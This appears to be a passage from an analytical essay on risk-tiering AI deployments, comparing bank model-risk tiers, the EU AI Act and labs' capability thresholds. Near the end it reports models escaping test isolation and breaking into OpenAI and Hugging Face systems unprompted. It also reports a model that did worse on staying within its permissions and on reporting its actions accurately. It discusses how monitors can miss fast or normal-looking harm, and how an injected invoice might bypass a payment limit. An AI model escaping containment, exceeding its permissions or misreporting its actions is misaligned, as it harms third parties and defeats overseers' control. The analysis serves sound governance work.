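With equal weights, this is the ordinary average in the table. If Tier 1 begins at 3.5 and Tier 2 at 2.5, the research agent is in Tier 1, the chatbot in Tier 2 and the drafting assistant in Tier 3. These placements seem reasonable. The payments agent scores 3.4, which puts it in Tier 2 with the chatbot.

That seems wrong for an agent with the highest possible scores for both consequence and irreversibility. In an average, a low score on one factor offsets a high score on another, so the pilot's small size cancels out much of the effect of those two scores. A worse case would be a tool that advises engineers at a single chemical plant on when to open a relief valve. It might score 5 for consequence, 5 for irreversibility and 1 for everything else. Its average would be 2.6, below the chatbot's and barely above the cut-off for Tier 3.

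There is a respectable case for averaging all the same. Suppose each step on the consequence scale means that one failure does ten times as much harm, and each step on the exposure scale means ten times as many failures. Then expected harm is proportional to

$$10^{c} \times 10^{e} = 10^{c+e}$$

where $c$ is the consequence score and $e$ the exposure score. Adding the scores is then the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. The chatbot's two scores add up to 8 and the payments agent's to 6, so the chatbot should do about a hundred times as much harm in total. On this view, a company that sends its best reviewers to the payments pilot is neglecting its customers for the sake of a more dramatic accident.

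The argument works only if the steps are about tenfold, which few scoring sheets establish, and it does not justify adding in data sensitivity or autonomy. It also assumes that harms of different sizes are interchangeable. A company can refund $50 to each of 10,000 customers, but it cannot compensate for a fatal explosion by avoiding many small refunds. Exposure is also low only because the agent is in a pilot, and it will rise if the bank likes the results. A single extra point would take the average to 3.6 and put the agent in Tier 1, but by then the bank would have made its decision based on a Tier 2 review.

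Changing the weights is only a partial repair. If consequence and irreversibility count double, the payments agent scores 3.9 and moves to Tier 1, but the relief-valve tool rises only to 3.3 and stays in Tier 2. Raising the weights again could move it too, but it is hard to justify counting irreversibility 2.5 times as much as autonomy, except that doing so produces the desired tier. An owner who wants a different tier can justify different weights equally well.

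### Letting one severe score decide

The second method adds a rule that some scores are severe enough to settle the matter by themselves. With $c$ for consequence, $r$ for irreversibility and $S$ for the average, it might be:

$$
\text{Tier} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } c = 5 \text{ or } r = 5 \text{ or } S \ge 3.5 \\
2 & \text{if none of these holds and } S \ge 2.5 \\
3 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
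$$

The payments agent and the relief-valve tool move to Tier 1, and the other three deployments stay in their current tiers. AI labs' capability thresholds work similarly, since a single dangerous ability is enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

The rule increases reviewers' workload. In the earlier example of a bank with 800 entries, a full validation took twelve person-weeks and a light one took one. If the rule moves another 40 entries into Tier 1, the bank needs 440 more person-weeks a year, or nearly ten more people. A bank that doesn't hire them will spread its existing reviewers more thinly, and the payments agent could get a shallower review in Tier 1 than it would have had in a less crowded Tier 2.

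The rule also makes the line between a 4 and a 5 very important. If the payments agent scored 4 for both consequence and irreversibility, its average would be 3.0 and the rule would not apply. The company therefore needs to define a 5 more carefully than any other score. "Could lose more than $1 million before anyone can stop it" is a usable definition, while "severe" will mean something different in each department.

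### Listing the uses in advance

A third method replaces scores with a list of high-risk uses. A deployment is high-risk if its use is on the list.

The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area the Act names particular uses. Under essential services, it lists AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. A credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk whether the lender has a hundred customers or ten million. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk.

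The Act originally applied the main duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

None of the four deployments, as described here, is on the list. The chatbot has to tell people they are talking to a machine, but that is a separate duty. The Act is mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and paying a supplier's invoice doesn't affect those. The list may serve that purpose well, but a company that used it to rank its own deployments would miss both agents.

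Shorter lists have similar gaps. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, recommends three tiers for banks in his newsletter. The high tier is for AI that directly touches credit decisions, money-laundering controls, capital or customer outcomes. The medium tier is for AI that informs human decisions with material consequences. The low tier is for productivity, drafting, summarisation and internal tooling. He thinks a bank with a finished inventory could classify everything in it in a day.

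| Deployment | Average | Average with the severity rule | EU list | Meghji's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | not listed | low |
| Customer-service chatbot | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | not listed | high or low |
| Payments agent (pilot) | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | not listed | unclear |
| Lab's research agent | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | not listed | low |

Meghji wrote his list for banks, so applying it to a lab's research agent is a little unfair. The test is still useful because the agent is an internal tool, and "internal tooling" sounds harmless. The payments agent falls between his categories, since it makes a payment itself rather than informing a person who does. The chatbot seems to belong in the high tier because it can affect customer outcomes directly, yet Meghji imagines an examiner asking a bank why its chatbot is in the low tier, presumably because he is thinking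 of one that gives out branch opening hours.

Lists are also harder to apply than they look. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI by companies, tried to classify 106 corporate AI systems under the draft EU AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not tell for the other 40%. The final Act is clearer in places but has more exceptions. For example, a listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. The provider makes the initial judgement and must document it.

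A list of uses makes a tier harder to dispute. The owner of a system that decides who gets a mortgage can argue for a consequence score of 4, but can hardly argue that the system has nothing to do with credit. A sensible combination would start with a short list of uses that always go into Tier 1, then apply the severity rule, and use the average only to sort what remains. The list should only raise tiers, because if a list of harmless uses could lower them, owners would have an incentive to describe their tools as drafting assistance.

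### Whether to count the controls

The payments agent's score of 5 for consequence may seem too high, because its inventory entry limits it to $500 a payment and $10,000 a day, all to approved suppliers. Its owner could reasonably argue that consequence should be a 2, because a bad day would cost the bank $10,000, and that irreversibility should be a 3, because most of the 40 suppliers would return an overpayment if asked. With these honest scores, the average would fall to 2.4 and the severity rule would no longer apply, so the agent would move from Tier 1 to Tier 3.

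The disagreement is about whether to score a deployment with or without its controls. The OCC leaves room for both, because its suggested bases for classification include the degree of human oversight, which is a control, as well as the potential consequences of failure.

Scoring the agent with its controls taken into account is circular. The $500 limit puts the agent in Tier 3, where reviewers do very little, so nobody independent tests whether the limit works. If a programmer set the limit in the agent's instructions instead of in the payment system, a cleverly worded invoice might get around it, and the bank would find out by losing money.

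It is safer for a bank to score the deployment as if its controls might fail, and to use that score to set how closely reviewers examine it. If reviewers find that the payment system enforces the limit on the agent's payments and that the agent cannot change it, the bank can relax some of the later checks. Owners will object that this punishes them for building good controls. They have a point, and a bank that never gives credit for tested controls will get fewer of them. The bank should give that credit only after the control has been tested.

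### Whether two people reach the same tier

A tiering scheme is not much use if the tier depends on who fills in the form. There seems to be little published research on whether different people give the same bank model the same tier, but the evidence from other fields with similar scoring schemes is discouraging.

The closest equivalent is in software security, where staff rate the flaws they find with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A person answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score falls into a band such as "medium" or "critical", which helps companies decide what to fix first. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 users of the system and found that they answered some questions inconsistently, even for very common kinds of flaw. When 59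 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave a different severity rating.

Most of these people disagreed with themselves, even though they were rating software flaws, which are fairly concrete, under a public standard with years of documentation. A manager who scores a chatbot's "autonomy" from 1 to 5 is answering a vaguer question, probably with much less practice.

When several banks lend jointly to one company, each may estimate how likely that company is to default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared these estimates and found systematic differences between banks rating the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Lower estimates reduce the capital that regulators require a bank to hold, so these banks had the most to gain from reporting them.

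Experts disagree about whole categories of AI as well. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting Comptroller from 2021 to 2025, writes in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre that leading institutions typically treat consumer-facing AI as higher risk. That would put the chatbot near the top, whereas Meghji's examiner finds it at the bottom.

Disagreement between raters matters more when a deployment is close to a cut-off. The drafting assistant's five scores add up to 9, and it would need 13 to reach Tier 2, so raters can differ by a few points without changing its tier. The payments agent's scores add up to 17, one point short of the 18 needed for an average of 3.5. Without the severity rule, a rater who scores its exposure 1 and another who scores it 2 would put it in different tiers.

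A company can measure its own disagreement cheaply. Two people score the same 30 entries without consulting each other, and the company counts how often they choose the same tier. The raw percentage can flatter a scheme, because if nearly everything is in Tier 3 then two people will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

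Here $p_o$ is the share of entries on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each tier. Suppose two raters agree on 24 of the 30 entries, or 80%, and would agree on 65% by chance. Then kappa is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The six disagreements are probably more useful than the kappa value, because they show which definitions the raters read differently.

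### Owners who score low

Incentives mostly push tiers down, whereas honest disagreement should raise them about as often as it lowers them. The owner of a deployment usually wants it in use soon, and a higher tier means more documents, more tests and a longer wait. The owner also knows the deployment best, so a company will be tempted to let the owner score it.

Regulators may be adding to the temptation for owners to claim a low tier. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, argued in a speech in July 2026 that low-risk uses of AI should get a lighter regulatory touch, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. Meghji tells banks that a document setting out their tiers is the one thing that "unlocks the lighter touch". Both are right that a bank should not examine a summarising tool as if it set loan-loss reserves. But owners will claim low tiers more often as the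 benefits of a low tier increase.

There is good evidence that banks respond to this incentive. Under international rules adopted in the 2000s, regulators let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against each loan. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans in Germany and found that banks systematically under-reported risk under the new approach, especially when they had more to gain. They did this even though the regulator could check the loans against later defaults, a type of check that internal AI questionnaires rarely have.

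An owner can score a system too low without lying outright. The chatbot scores 15 in total and would drop into Tier 3 at 12. Its owner could reach 12 by lowering consequence from 3 to 2 because most questions are trivial, irreversibility from 2 to 1 because staff can correct mistakes, and autonomy from 2 to 1 because the chatbot only produces text. A reviewer who challenged any one of these changes would seem pedantic.

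The usual remedy is to have someone other than the owner set the tier. The owner supplies facts, such as the number of customers and the list of permissions, and a person outside the owner's department turns them into scores. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to reassess tiers independently and wants a periodic review of the whole tiering approach. Meghji's advice to write down the criteria before classifying anything also helps, because a bank that writes them afterwards can make them fit the tiers it already wanted.

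If owners are lowering their scores to stay under a cut-off, the inventory will show many deployments with averages just under it and few just over it. A company with 60 deployments between 3.2 and 3.4 and only 15 between 3.6 and 3.8 should have someone else rescore a sample of the 60. The pattern isn't proof, since the true scores may not be evenly spread, but the company can investigate it without accusing anyone.

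### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

A low tier that was correct when assigned can also be out of date five years later. People rarely complain about a low tier, and those who could notice the error spend their time on the high tiers.

TD Bank is an extreme example of this, although its case concerned money laundering and not a model inventory. American banks have to watch for suspicious transactions and report them. They do much of this with software that applies "scenarios", rules that flag unusual activity, to the types of transaction the bank chooses to monitor. A bank can reasonably watch some types more closely than others, but leaving a type out is like creating a bottom tier with no checks.

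In October 2024 TD's American bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to the US Department of Justice's announcement, the bank deliberately left all domestic automated clearing house transfers (electronic payments used for wages and bills), most cheques and many other types of transaction out of its automated monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, about $18.3 trillion of transactions, 92% of its total volume, went unmonitored. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

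TD added no new monitoring scenarios and made no material changes to existing ones from at least 2014 until late 2022. During that time it introduced Zelle, a service that lets people send each other money within minutes, without making sure its monitoring covered it. The Justice Department linked the neglect to what executives called a "flat cost paradigm", which required budgets not to rise from year to year even as the bank's profits and risks grew. TD agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and other authorities, and the OCC capped the size of its American banks.

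The bank's auditors and regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring, so ignorance was not the main problem. Executives were unwilling to pay for the measures a better scoring form would have required, so it would be wrong to blame the formula. The case better shows what happens when a category gets no attention. Unmonitored transactions produce no alerts, and a manager who wants to keep costs flat can take the lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

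The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a company monitors only its Tier 1 and Tier 2 deployments, nearly all the incidents it records will come from those tiers, and its figures will seem to confirm that Tier 3 is safe. The AI equivalent of Zelle is a deployment that goes live before anyone has scored it. A company can treat every unscored deployment as Tier 1, which gives owners a reason to have their deployments scored quickly.

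For the older entries, each tier can have an expiry date, and somebody can re-score a random sample of the bottom tier every year. The sample need not be large. If a share $q$ of the tier's entries belong higher up, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is about

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 5% of entries are in the wrong tier, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The bank with 720 lightly checked entries would need to re-score one in twelve. A sample that small may well miss a single disastrous entry, so it can test the tiering scheme overall but can't confirm that each deployment is in the right tier.

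### Hsu on category errors

Expiry dates and samples can correct a deployment's tier when it is wrong. They help less if the tiers or factors are badly chosen, because a second rater using the same form will repeat the mistake. Hsu worries about this danger in his Systemic Risk Centre essay, where he describes two kinds of category error from recent financial history.

One mistake is to put very different things in the same category. In the early 2000s, rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, both to solid corporate debt and to securities built from layers of risky mortgages. Investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low-risk. This was convenient for almost everyone involved, and Hsu says it contributed significantly to the 2008 financial crisis.

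The other mistake is to keep using categories that have gone out of date. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, banks and supervisors estimated how quickly deposits might leave using categories such as whether they came from consumers or businesses and whether they paid interest. When confidence failed, the distinction that mattered was whether a deposit was insured. Uninsured depositors withdrew their money from Silicon Valley Bank and from other banks too.

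Both errors could recur in AI tiering. A bottom tier for "internal tools" that holds both a drafting assistant and a lab's research agent would repeat the AAA mistake. A bank that ranked its agents by exposure and purpose alone would be using categories designed for models that only produced estimates, much as supervisors sorted deposits by categories that no longer predicted which depositors would run. Banks now also need to distinguish agents by autonomy and permissions, and they may need further distinctions later.

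Hsu adds that such errors compound, because a mistaken category encourages people to build up risk where nobody is checking for it. Once AAA securities counted as safe, banks had a reason to make more of them. Similarly, if tools that only suggest actions go in Tier 3 and tools that take actions go in Tier 1, teams will design tools that suggest actions and have a person click "approve" several hundred times a day. The form would record human oversight and a low tier, but reviewers who watched the person work for an hour would probably score the tool differently.

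Hsu also points out that a bank can put a system in the wrong category before anyone scores it. Banks govern models, software and outside services through separate procedures, often run by different departments, and a chatbot from a lab has features of all three. His example is an AI coding platform, which a bank may govern under its rules for software and vendors but not under model risk management. Nobody would then give it a materiality score. The lab could fail to score its research agent, which also writes code, for the same reason.

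He thinks a bank can respond by forcing AI into its existing procedures, joining those procedures together around each use, or writing a new framework for AI alone. He does not think any one of these responses suits every bank yet, and he wants banks and supervisors to revisit the choice often. The OCC, which he no longer leads, has since told examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, because SI can introduce or worsen risks that banks already track, such as credit and compliance risk. The OCC's framework looks closest to the second response, because it emphasizes individual uses and adds to existing practice.

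Hsu's evidence consists of historical analogies that are a little loose. The AAA grade failed partly because the agencies' models were wrong and issuers paid for the ratings, and narrower categories would not have fixed either problem. He gives no example of a bank's AI tiers going wrong. His preference for judging by outcomes is also hard to apply when assigning a first tier, because a new deployment has no outcomes yet.

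One of his examples does show why a scoring form should record which account an agent can reach and how much money is in it. He quotes a prompt that tells a chatbot to act as a professional portfolio strategist with full control over its trades, and notes that an agent set up this way could enter credentials into a brokerage site and trade without further human help. The prompt came from a high-school student's experiment, which began with $100, but a pension fund could use nearly the same words. If the form recorded only what the tool is and what it is for, the entries for the two deployments would be identical.

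## How AI labs already sort their models

Labs already rank their models by what they can do. A lab has to judge how dangerous a new model is before it knows who the customers will be, so it tests whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. If it could, the model has reached a capability threshold, and the lab's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

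*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most describe such thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting their development plans. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, though legislators in California, New York and the EU have since built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

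### The thresholds and who applies them

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon of that kind without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. The third threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access, independence and capacity for deception to commit serious sabotage. The fourth concerns AI that could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams, though Anthropic currently assesses this only for AI research.

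OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

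Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels" for severe harm. In April Google added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe. Besides weapons, hacking and AI research, Google looks at manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It tests models with the extra tools and computing power that a determined outsider would add. It also uses alert thresholds to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

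| Lab | Levels | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards, and a published assessment of the remaining risk |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the company's leadership decides | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
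| Google DeepMind | Tracked and critical levels | "The appropriate governance function" | A review of the remaining risk before release, with a safety case at critical levels |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

All three labs make the decision themselves. At Anthropic, which describes its process in the most detail, experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, other staff criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that rivals' models pose the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

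OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the advisory role to a group of leaders from across the company. The staff who support such decisions can also change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. Google does not name its governance function. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises Google for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

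The labs also differ in how firmly a threshold binds them. OpenAI rules out deploying a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI recounts. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful lab stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. A bank's tier 1 has no such exception, so a bank must validate its loan-loss model even if a competitor skips validating its own.

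### Threshold decisions in 2026

Anthropic's biology decisions were the most routine. In September, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower weapons threshold, according to the model's system card. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

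Crossing the higher threshold would have changed less than a bank might expect from a change of tier. At the lower threshold, Anthropic already uses filters that block dangerous requests, rewards people who find ways past them, and guards against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of request, and it would advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

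The threshold for AI research has been harder to define. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The new pace must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has observed over an extended period without such help. If the overall pace is constant or slowing, the threshold is not met, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, so if ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by $9^2 = 81$.

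On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been up to October 2025. Because Anthropic did not identify a particular model that had crossed the threshold, an inventory that recorded capability class only as a property of each model could not have recorded the decision.

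On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and said its largest planned run was still on hold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it to carry on, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

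By 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser during expert-led tests and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave the model the company's first Critical rating, the highest level, but judged its safeguards good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. The rating delayed the model and led to added safeguards, but did not prevent its public release.

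On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope of its permissions, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately.

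Neither evaluation measures a dangerous ability. OpenAI released a model with its highest capability rating and, less than four weeks later, withheld the next one because of how it behaved. A bank would recognise this as a failed validation, since the model did not work as intended, whatever its rank. The decision also suggests that capability thresholds matter less to releases than the labs' policies imply. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

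### Stronger access for vetted users

A lab can also release one model on different terms to different people. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had access at launch and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI reserved Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so it has at least three settings depending on the user.

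Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Under a rule it introduced in 2024, the safeguards on a public version had to withstand intensive attempts to break them. Access controls and monitoring were enough for versions limited to trusted users or the company's own staff. Google may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the remaining risk.

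These tiers rank users by how much the lab trusts them. A bank does something similar when it checks a customer's identity before opening an account. But vetting users does not measure how much harm an honest mistake would do. A reputable hospital would pass any identity check and could then connect the model to its drug-ordering system, where a mistake could harm patients.

Vetting users does not protect anyone from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate risk from malicious users, and one that also exists during internal development. A lab's own staff are often the users with the fewest restrictions. Google considers background checks and access limits sufficient for now against misuse by insiders. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that would apply even to a lab's chief executive.

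### Ranking the model and ranking the use

A capability threshold is closest to what banks call inherent risk, because both describe the model before any particular use is considered. Google calls one stage of its process an inherent risk assessment, in which it examines what a model could contribute to harm without safeguards. OpenAI likewise reported Astra's hacking results with the less restricted Daybreak Blue access. Labs therefore ignore controls when they rank a model and consider them only when they decide whether to release it.

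But inherent risk in a bank is mostly the risk of error, while capability thresholds address the harm a model could do by being right. Instructions for making a nerve agent are more dangerous when they are accurate, so a validator who tested only for mistakes would give an excellent report to a model with expert knowledge of weapons.

Materiality tiers rank how a model is used, so they can differ completely from a ranking by capability. If the four example deployments run on the same model, they share a capability class, but the drafting assistant is in Tier 3 and the research agent is in Tier 1. A plain regression that controls a chemical plant's relief valve has none of the abilities that labs classify as dangerous, but its use belongs in Tier 1.

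The labs' documents do not completely separate capability from use. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and its sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access, which is nearly a definition of materiality. One of Google's levels applies when a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, so an equally capable but unused model would not meet it.

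Safeguards also depend on use. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misuse when OpenAI deploys the model externally, and probably for safeguards against misbehaviour when it uses the model widely internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sorts the company's protections by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. This ranks uses only coarsely, since it puts every external use in a single group.

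### What a lab can and cannot see

A lab could not score most external uses even if it tried. With the payments agent, for example, the lab may see the text of an invoice and the agent's request to pay $480, depending on the contract. It does not see whether the payment system enforces the $500 limit, whether anyone reviews the payment, or how soon the bank would notice a fraud. The request would look the same whether it came from a pilot with 40 suppliers or from an agent that can empty the company's account.

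Labs also know things that deployers cannot find out. A lab can notice the same trick being used in attacks on a hundred of its customers, while a company that deploys a customer-service chatbot sees only its own conversations. Deployers also have no sensible way to test whether their model could help design a pathogen, and a bank probably should not run such tests.

This suggests a division of labour:

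| Task | Lab | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Test for them and publish the model's class | Record the class in the inventory |
| Users | Vet accounts and watch for misuse across customers | Control which staff and customers can reach the model |
| Permissions | Explain how the model behaves with tools | Set the limits and test them |
| Materiality | Ask about the highest-stakes uses | Score every use |

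OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an October 2026 policy paper, proposes a similar split for security. Governments would require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. In his Systemic Risk Centre essay, Michael Hsu, the former Acting Comptroller, suggests considering whether AI could use something like cloud computing's "shared responsibility model", which divides duties between the provider and the customer according to the arrangement.

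Dividing responsibility between a lab and its customer according to what each controls leaves some risks that neither checks. A lab may assume that a hospital has a pharmacist checking each order, while the hospital assumes that the lab has tested the model on drug doses. A question in the contract would help, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could ask it, since the officer already reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also expects that its sabotage threshold may eventually apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings, which would require knowing what those customers let the model do.

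### Who proposes to borrow from banks

There seem to be few published proposals to apply bank model risk management to frontier labs. The former supervisors who write about the subject focus mostly on AI inside banks. Hsu, for example, argues that standard validation techniques do not work on generative AI. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more confident in existing methods and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. Neither proposes that OpenAI keep a bank-style inventory.

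AI labs tend to look to engineering. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a lab continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It draws comparisons with aviation and nuclear power, which makes sense for a lab worried about one catastrophic failure. Aviation is a less useful guide for a company that has to rank many small uses of the same model, which is what a bank's inventory is for.

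### The case for adding materiality tiers

Labs have the most to gain from tiering the agents they use internally. A lab knows what these agents can access, employs the people who use them, and cannot leave the tiering to a deployer. Two copies of one model may have very different permissions, one to summarise papers and the other to change training code. A capability threshold cannot rank one copy above the other because both are the same model.

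The best evidence that internal uses need ranking is an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered highest-risk, which was internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

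The incident also shows that tiering can miss risks. OpenAI had sensibly ranked its work by risk, yet the harm came from a test, which sounds safe in the same way "internal tooling" does. The scoring form needs a question about what the model could reach if it left the test environment, because the purpose of the test reveals very little about that.

Customers in high-stakes settings are another reason. The labs' policies on catastrophic risk barely cover ordinary errors, which Anthropic leaves to its other policies and research. A model well below any capability threshold may still give a wrong drug dose that kills a patient. Deployers should do most of the work of guarding against such errors, but a lab could give a hospital better test results, or more help setting up the model, than it gives a company that uses the model to write slogans.

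A lab also has to prioritize among its agents because reviewers and computing power are scarce. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. Human reviewers are harder to get than machines, so a lab has even more reason to choose which agents they review.

Part of OpenAI's approach is to monitor behaviour instead of ranking agents in advance. Cheap detectors examine everything the monitored models write and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive investigators. Because this sorts behaviour as it happens, it can catch an agent whose owner scored it too low. It works less well when an agent takes a single disastrous action quickly, because OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and a payment may go through in seconds. The detectors could also miss harmful behaviour that looks normal. A lab would therefore still want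 to know beforehand which agents could do disastrous damage.

### The case against

Critics could fairly object that the harms labs fear most have little to do with business exposure. A person who wants to make a biological weapon does not need a large contract. Let $N$ be the number of people who can reach a model, $p$ the share who want to cause mass deaths and could do so with the model's help, and $f$ the chance that such a person gets past the safeguards. The expected number who succeed in getting that help is

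$$N \times p \times f$$

The value of the customer's loans or the importance of its product appears nowhere in this formula.

Suppose $p$ is one in ten million. A lab with 500 million users then has about 50 dangerous people among them. A deployer with 20,000 staff has about one chance in 500 of employing even one, and could reasonably score the risk close to zero. But 25,000 deployers of that size would together employ all 50. Each could be right about its own staff while the lab had a serious problem, so the lab has to set the safeguards for everyone.

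One persistent user may be enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement. Still, if each attempt were independent, a user who made ten would get at least one past the refusals with probability

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including detectors and account bans, and real attempts are not independent. The calculation still shows why a lab cannot relax just because most of its customers are harmless.

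A low-stakes use also doesn't make a dangerous model safe. If users of the drafting assistant can type anything they like, it is also a general-purpose model, and an employee who uses it to write minutes could ask it about pathogens. Someone who stole the model would be free of every limit the deployer had set and could choose how to use it, so protection against theft has to depend on what the model can do.

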